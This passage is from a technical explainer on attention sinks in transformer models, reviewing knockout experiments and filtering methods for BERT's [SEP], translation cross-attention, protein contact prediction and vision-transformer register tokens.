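Across the 448 heads, the correlation between attention to the names and the effect of ablation was 0.01. The head that put the most attention on the names (74.8%) wasn't among the 20 with the largest effects. The two heads with the largest effects were almost equally important, but one put 71.8% of its attention on the names and the other almost none.

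The difference between 0.73 and 0.01 comes partly from the methods. The researchers tested layers by blocking only attention from [MASK] to the names, but tested heads by replacing their whole output at every position. A head with no attention from [MASK] to the name could still affect the result by changing the name's vector before [MASK] attends to it in a later layer. The head effects were also small and noisy, with the largest at 8.8 percentage points on 80 questions, and noise weakens correlations. Blocking attention from [MASK] to the names in one head at a time would be a fairer comparison. The result is still strong evidence against choosing important heads by looking for the darkest cells.

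Before the experiments, the researchers made 12 predictions based on the input's layout and earlier findings about encoders, and nine were wrong. For example, they expected Laya to read the names in the first third of the network, but blocking there had almost no effect.

The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and it covers one architecture. A language model wrote and labelled all the questions, which use four familiar sets of options and average about 100 tokens. In the released version of Laya, the same knockout cut errors from 54.1% to 28.1%, a much smaller drop than in the fine-tuned version. The study also doesn't test [CLS] or [SEP] as sinks. The knockout of the text included the closing separator, which received 5.8% of the [MASK] tokens' attention, but all the other tokens could still attend to it.

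### Published tests that come close to a sink

Published experiments that block only [SEP] in a BERT-type encoder are hard to find. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, studied a search model built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They used activation patching, which copies a vector or a head's output from one run of the model into another. They added a search term to a document, copied parts of that run into a run where a filler word replaced the term, and measured how much of the increase in relevance score this restored. They found a group of heads that detect repeated terms. Unimportant tokens attended heavily to [SEP], while repeated relevant terms didn't. This pattern in the attention map fits the no-op account, but the patching didn't test the sink itself.

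Rulli and colleagues' study of diffusion models is the closest test of a sink with attention in both directions. Besides the math problems, they used programming tasks, where blocking one sink left the three diffusion models' scores unchanged or slightly higher, while the decoder's score fell from 0.66 to zero. But they didn't block ordinary tokens that receive the same amount of attention, so it isn't clear whether the models need the sinks less than other tokens or can tolerate losing any token that receives that much attention.

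In image encoders, a token with this position in the map can be essential. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) left [CLS] out of its masking tests because blocking it caused an extreme drop in accuracy.

### A proposed test for [SEP]

The missing comparison would be between [SEP] and content tokens that receive the same amount of attention. As with renormalising, blocking tokens with a combined weight of $m$ before the softmax multiplies the rest of the row by $1/(1-m)$, whichever tokens they were. Matching $m$ therefore keeps this side effect the same size. The test could run as follows on pretrained BERT:

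1. Choose a window of about four layers, such as layers 6 to 9, where [SEP] receives over half of the attention.
2. Block attention from the words to both [SEP] tokens in every head of the window, and measure the increase in the loss on masked-word and next-sentence prediction.
3. In a separate run, block randomly chosen content tokens whose combined weight in each row equals that of [SEP]. Repeat with many random choices.
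4. Repeat both knockouts by setting the weights to zero after the softmax, without rescaling the rest.

In many rows of these layers, the content tokens won't have enough weight to match [SEP]. The researcher can then remove a smaller, fixed amount from both. In row A, removing 0.10 would lower [SEP] from 0.80 to 0.70 in one run and "mouse" from 0.12 to 0.02 in the other. In row B, the content tokens have a total weight of only 0.015, so the researcher can remove at most that much. The researcher also needs to recalculate the amounts in every layer, because a knockout in one layer changes the attention weights in the next.

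Step 4 matters because the two knockouts aren't equivalent even when they remove equal attention weight. Blocking [SEP] before the softmax moves weight from short value vectors to longer ones, so the head's output grows. Blocking words moves some of their weight to [SEP], so the output tends to shrink. Setting the weights to zero after the softmax removes only what the blocked tokens contributed.

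| [SEP] set to zero | [SEP] blocked, rest rescaled | Content tokens, both ways | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loss | Small loss | Large loss | [SEP] adds little, and the model tolerates its weight on other tokens |
| Small loss | Large loss | Large loss | [SEP] adds little but keeps weight away from tokens where it would do harm |
| Large loss | Either | Either | The model needs what [SEP] contributes |
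| Small loss | Small loss | Small loss | The model has other routes, or the task doesn't need these links |

With either of the first two outcomes, a reader could drop the [SEP] column when studying what the words contribute. The no-op account most directly predicts the second. With the third, the reader would have to keep [SEP] in the map. If the loss is also about as large as for the content tokens, the attention weight would be a fair guide to how important [SEP] is in those layers.

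The last outcome would call for a wider window or harder test sentences. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which tests an artificial sink token in a Llama decoder, has a useful design for finding the right range of layers. It blocks the token in one layer at a time, then in every layer from the first up to a chosen one, and then in every layer from a chosen one to the last. The same series in BERT could show whether [SEP] stops mattering from layer 5 on, as the gradients suggest.

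## Sinks in encoders for translation, proteins and images

Excluding [CLS] and [SEP] by name works for BERT because every input contains them and researchers already know that they are sinks. Encoders for other tasks have different sinks. In a translation model, most of the attention can go to the end-of-sentence token. In an image model, it can go to a patch of sky, which has no name to filter by.

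### The end-of-sentence token in translation

NLLB-200, Meta's model for translating between 200 languages, has an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. The decoder reads the encoder's output through cross-attention, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's final vectors. A cross-attention map therefore has one row for each token of the translation and one column for each token of the source sentence. Each row still sums to 1, but the map shows how the decoder weights the encoder's output, not how the source tokens attend to each other inside the encoder, so a sink in a cross-attention map doesn't imply a sink in the encoder's self-attention maps, or vice versa.

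Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured cross-attention in the 600-million-parameter version of the model, using 1,000 English sentences, each translated into four African languages.

| Translation into | Content tokens | Punctuation | Language tags | Special tokens, mainly end-of-sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 16.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
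| Kikuyu | 9.4% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 86.6% |
| Somali | 13.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 82.3% |
| Luo | 9.2% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 85.7% |

On average, the end-of-sentence token gets about 83% of the attention and the content tokens get about 12%. The source sentences average 22.4 tokens, so 83% is about 19 times what the token would get if attention were spread evenly. In German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, the content tokens get 17% to 20%.

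A filter based on a guess about which tokens are sinks could easily have missed this one. Mutisya and Mugane first suspected the language tags, which mark the language of each text and, like the end-of-sentence token, appear in every input. But the tags get only about 2% of the attention. Elsewhere they report 40% to 45% for the tags and 30% to 35% for the content tokens, which doesn't fit their table. They attribute the sink to the end-of-sentence token's identity, not its position, but that token always comes last in the source, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

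Their content-only filter removes language tags, 32 punctuation marks and all special tokens, then renormalises each row in every head and layer before averaging. When content tokens hold 12% of the attention, this multiplies a typical weight by about eight. They measured how evenly attention spreads over the source sentence by the cosine similarity between the average row and a uniform one. Filtering raised this score from 36.7% to 70.7% in teacher forcing, where the decoder receives the correct translation up to each word, and from 28.7% to 53.8% in generation, where the decoder continues from its own output.

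Mutisya and Mugane conclude that raw attention underestimates similarity by nearly half, but their similarity score doesn't measure how well source and target words correspond, and one heavy column is enough to lower it. In a 22-token sentence, a sink with 83% of the attention limits the score to 26% even if the other 21 tokens share the rest equally. Removing the sink then raises the score to 100%, so the increase mainly confirms that the sink was large. The reported averages can exceed 26% because sink shares and sentence lengths vary.

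Filtering widened the gap between teacher forcing and generation from 8.0 to 16.9 percentage points, but it also nearly doubled both scores, so the gap relative to the teacher-forcing score rose only from 22% to 24%. The paper presents the wider gap as a signal that had been hidden by the sink. It also describes attention as more diffuse in generation, but the lower score there means that attention is more concentrated.

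Their findings about single languages need similar care. After filtering, Somali had both the highest entropy and the strongest preference for nearby source positions, which they link to its verb-final word order. This is weak evidence about grammar, because Somali's entropy is only 0.09 bits higher than Kikuyu's. The entropies also range from 6.50 to 6.89 bits, which is too high for ordinary single rows, since an even spread over 22 tokens has only 4.5 bits.

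The filter might remove a real correspondence in the row where the decoder produces its own end-of-sentence token. The decoder may need a signal that the source has ended, and attention to the source's end-of-sentence token could supply it. A study of where translations stop should therefore keep that token's column.

### Special tokens in protein models

Protein language models treat a protein as a sentence whose tokens are amino acids. In *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020), Vig, Madani and colleagues studied five such models, including TapeBert, a base-sized BERT trained on 31 million protein sequences. They excluded attention to [SEP] from their analysis, citing the no-op account, and attention to [CLS], because the pretraining task doesn't explicitly use that token.

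They then looked only at attention weights above 0.3 and counted how many of these strong links joined amino acids in contact. Two amino acids are in contact if they are within 8 angstroms of each other in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the sequence. In TapeBert's best head, 44.7% of the strong links were between amino acids in contact, compared with 1.3% of all pairs. The best head of the largest model reached 63.2%. The models had learned only from sequences.

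The threshold also filters out rows dominated by sinks. Vig and colleagues don't mention renormalising, and with raw weights, no amino acid can exceed 0.3 in a row that gives [SEP] 0.7 or more, so the threshold excludes that row. The 44.7% is therefore a share of the head's strong links, not of all its attention. A head needed only 100 strong links across the 5,000 sampled proteins to enter the results, so a head that sends nearly all its attention to [SEP] could still rank highly. Renormalising first would admit many more rows, including ones like row B in the earlier example. The raw threshold is safer here, provided that readers can see how many links each head's percentage is based on.

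Some properties belong to a single amino acid instead of a pair. One TapeBert head directed about half of its strong links to binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, although these make up only 4.8% of positions. The same head directed 64% of its strong links to amino acids that the cell chemically modifies after building the protein, which make up only 0.8% of positions. Vig and colleagues compared their percentages with the background frequencies and with randomly shuffled attention weights. These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but a head that used these amino acids as sinks, producing vertical stripes in its attention map, would pass them too. Measuring the value vectors of these amino acids would help to determine whether they are sinks.

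### Average product correction

Contact is mutual, so a contact map is symmetric, while an attention map usually isn't. Contact predictors that work from attention therefore often drop the special tokens and add each map to its transpose (the same map with rows and columns swapped). Many also apply average product correction, a formula from earlier work on alignments of related proteins. It subtracts from each weight the value that its row and column sums would predict:

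$$a'_{ij} = a_{ij} - \frac{r_i\, c_j}{t}$$

Here $r_i$ is the sum of row $i$, $c_j$ the sum of column $j$, and $t$ the total of the map.

Suppose that all $n$ rows are identical, with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that sum to $w$. Then $r_i = w$, $c_j = n w_j$ and $t = n w$, so the correction subtracts

$$\frac{w \cdot n w_j}{n w} = w_j$$

from every weight in column $j$, and the whole map becomes zero. The same happens if the rows have the same proportions but different sums, as rows with different content masses can after a researcher hides the special tokens. Only departures from the shared pattern remain.

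In a complete attention map, every row sums to 1 and the total is $n$, so the correction subtracts each column's average. In the invented map of "the river froze", the weight from "froze" to [SEP] drops from 0.65 to −0.04, and the weight from "froze" to "river" drops from 0.25 to 0.12, so the link between the two words is now stronger than the link from "froze" to [SEP]. But the [SEP] column wasn't uniform, so the weight from [SEP] to itself is still 0.23, the largest value in the corrected map.

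The result also depends on when the researcher makes the map symmetric. Take four tokens whose rows are all 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with the sink first:

| Pair of tokens | Sum of both directions, uncorrected | Corrected, then made symmetric | Made symmetric, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sink with itself | 1.4 | 0 | −0.405 |
| The sink and another token | 0.8 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Two other tokens | 0.2 | 0 | −0.045 |

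Adding the transpose gives each pair the value $w_i + w_j$, which is no longer a product of a row factor and a column factor. If the original rows sum to 1, the correction leaves

$$-\frac{n}{2}\left(w_i - \frac{1}{n}\right)\left(w_j - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

This is positive when one token gets more than its even share and the other gets less. A sink therefore appears to be in contact with every ordinary token, even though the original map contained no information about pairs. Correcting the map before adding its transpose avoids this, as does removing the sink's row and column first, if the remaining weights are even.

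### Background patches in images

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Many vision transformers also add a [CLS] token, which collects information about the whole image. Bondarenko and colleagues, who also studied BERT, examined a small vision transformer with 22 million parameters. Most of its activation outliers were on uninformative patches, such as parts of the background. An attention head in the next layer put most of its attention on the same patches. Their value vectors were smaller than those of other patches, though not as close to zero as in BERT.

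This looks like the no-op pattern, but filtering out tokens by name can't remove it. Removing [CLS] would leave the background patches that act as sinks, and these might be in the top left corner of one image and near the right edge of the next.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied these patches in larger models. In the biggest version of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, 2.37% of the tokens had a final vector longer than 150, a hand-picked cutoff. Most other vectors were shorter than 100. The difference in length appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. These tokens usually belonged to patches that resembled their neighbours.

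The tokens with long vectors contained less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. A simple classifier could recover a patch's position from 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of the long ones. On a set of aircraft photographs, a classifier given a single long token identified the aircraft 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token and 87.3% for [CLS]. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses redundant patches to store, process and retrieve global information.

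That conclusion can be compatible with the no-op account, because a token can contain information that attention doesn't pass to other tokens. What attention passes on depends on the token's value vector. In OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions, Darcet and colleagues found that the outliers were visible in the keys and queries but not in the values. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) compares the length of a sink's value vector with the average length of the others in the same head. It calls a sink no-op-like if the ratio is at most 0.2 and broadcast-like if it is at least 0.5, and it finds both types in vision transformers.

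### Register tokens

Darcet and colleagues added a few extra learned tokens, called registers, to every input during training and discarded them at the output. With one register, the visible artefacts disappeared from the attention maps. Most of their experiments used four, which added less than 2% to the computation.

The unusually long vectors were now all in the registers. In the aircraft test, a single register scored 71.1%, close to the 73.3% for the long patch tokens of the same model without registers. *A Unifying View* reports that in the largest DINOv2 with four registers, the registers take nearly all the attention across the layers. The sink has therefore moved to tokens outside the image. The survey by Su and colleagues also describes registers as moving the sink without eliminating it.

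Image maps usually show only the [CLS] row of the last layer, averaged over its heads and arranged as a grid of patches. Registers have no place in that grid, so the map leaves out the attention they receive, and the colour scale adjusts to the largest remaining weight. A map that clearly shows a dog can therefore represent only a small part of the attention from [CLS]. The caption should give the share that went to the patches, just as a text map without [SEP] should give the content mass. Registers are becoming part of standard designs, and *ViT-5* (2026) includes four in every model.

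Cleaner maps don't necessarily mean that the model relies more on the object. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, measured which patch vector was most similar to the final [CLS] vector. In a standard vision transformer, this patch was inside the object's bounding box in 42.7% of images without registers and 41.5% with them. For a ResNet, an older type of image model without attention, the figure was 68.4%. These results don't contradict the cleaner maps, because they measure similarity rather than attention weights. But they suggest that the model still prefers the background after the long vectors are removed.

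### Registers without retraining

Retraining a large model to add registers is expensive. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) shows how to move the sink in a model that is already trained. In OpenCLIP, the long vectors first appear after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and the attention sinks appear right after them. Fewer than ten units in that network were consistently very active at the affected patches.

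Their method has three steps:

1. Find the patches with unusually long vectors in a set of images, and select the units with the highest average activity at those patches.
2. Add an extra token to the input, with all its numbers set to zero.
3. While the model runs, copy each selected unit's highest activity to the extra token and set it to zero everywhere else.

The extra token then becomes the sink, and the patches lose their long vectors. Changing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. OpenCLIP's accuracy at naming the object in an image stayed at 71.3%.

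The table compares the results for DINOv2. Object discovery measures how often a method finds an object's location from the model's internal vectors. The other two rows compare an outline of the object made from the [CLS] attention with a human-drawn one.

| Test | No registers | Trained registers | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object discovery (VOC 2007 photographs) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
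| Overlap with the true outline | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Pixels classified correctly | 87.6 | 91.4 | 87.6 |

The maps from the model with trained registers look cleaner than the original maps but overlap less with the objects, so how clean a map looks is a poor measure of its accuracy. That model was trained separately, so the registers may not explain the whole difference.

Jiang and colleagues also removed the sink by setting the selected units to zero without providing an extra token, which lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. When they then gave every attention head a fixed key and value vector, averaged over 1,000 images, accuracy returned to 71.3%. Something has to take the sink's place, but for this task it can be the same for every image. This is evidence against the idea that the model depends on image-specific information in the sink. It fits a constant or a no-op better,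 but the experiment can't separate those two because it replaced the keys as well as the values.

Adding empty tokens isn't enough by itself to remove sinks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on a robot-control model, describes inserting registers into an already trained model. Early in the next round of training, the registers had barely changed and the old sinks were still there.

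### Finding a sink without a name

A search for sinks should start with attention itself, because a sink's final vector isn't always unusually long. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found patches in the large version of DINOv2 that attracted a lot of attention without having unusually long vectors. They also found long vectors in several small models, so a model's size doesn't reliably indicate whether it has them.

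An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 has 196 patches, or 197 tokens with [CLS], so an even share of attention is 0.5% per token. If four patches of sky each get 15% of the attention in one head, each has a column sum of about 30, and a column-sum threshold of 10 finds all four.

Under the stricter rule in *A Unifying View*, a key token is a sink only if at least 90% of the query tokens put at least half of their attention on it. This rule doesn't depend on token names or input length, and it reliably identifies a single dominant sink. But it would miss the four patches, even though together they take 60% of the attention. For images, it makes sense to also apply the rule to the combined weight of the few heaviest columns.

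The [CLS] row can show sinks more clearly than the column averages. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* marks a patch as a sink if [CLS] attends to it more than [CLS] attends to itself, although this misses some of the patches with long vectors. For image models without a [CLS] token, Baxevanakis and colleagues average the attention each patch receives over all query tokens and heads, which gives the column averages again. Each layer needs its own measurement, because in some image models [CLS] is the sink in early layers and background patches are the sinks in later ones.

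None of these measurements distinguishes a sink from an important object, since a bird's head might also get 15% of the attention. For text, a researcher can check whether the same kind of token is a sink in many other inputs, but patches don't come in fixed kinds. The researcher can compare the lengths of the value vectors instead. If the sky patches have value vectors a tenth as long as the average and the bird's head has one of ordinary length, dropping the sky removes little of the attention head's output. A patch that gets a lot of attention and has a long value vector should stay in the map until a knockout shows whether the model's output depends on it. As with text, the researcher should choose the thresholds on a separate set of inputs.

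After the columns are dropped, a weaker sink may dominate the renormalised map, so it is worth measuring the map again. Removing the patches from the input is riskier, because *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* reports that other patches can then become sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* found that, in most of the models that answer questions about pictures, attention from a removed image sink went to the sink in the text rather than to the object in question, and the answers hardly changed.
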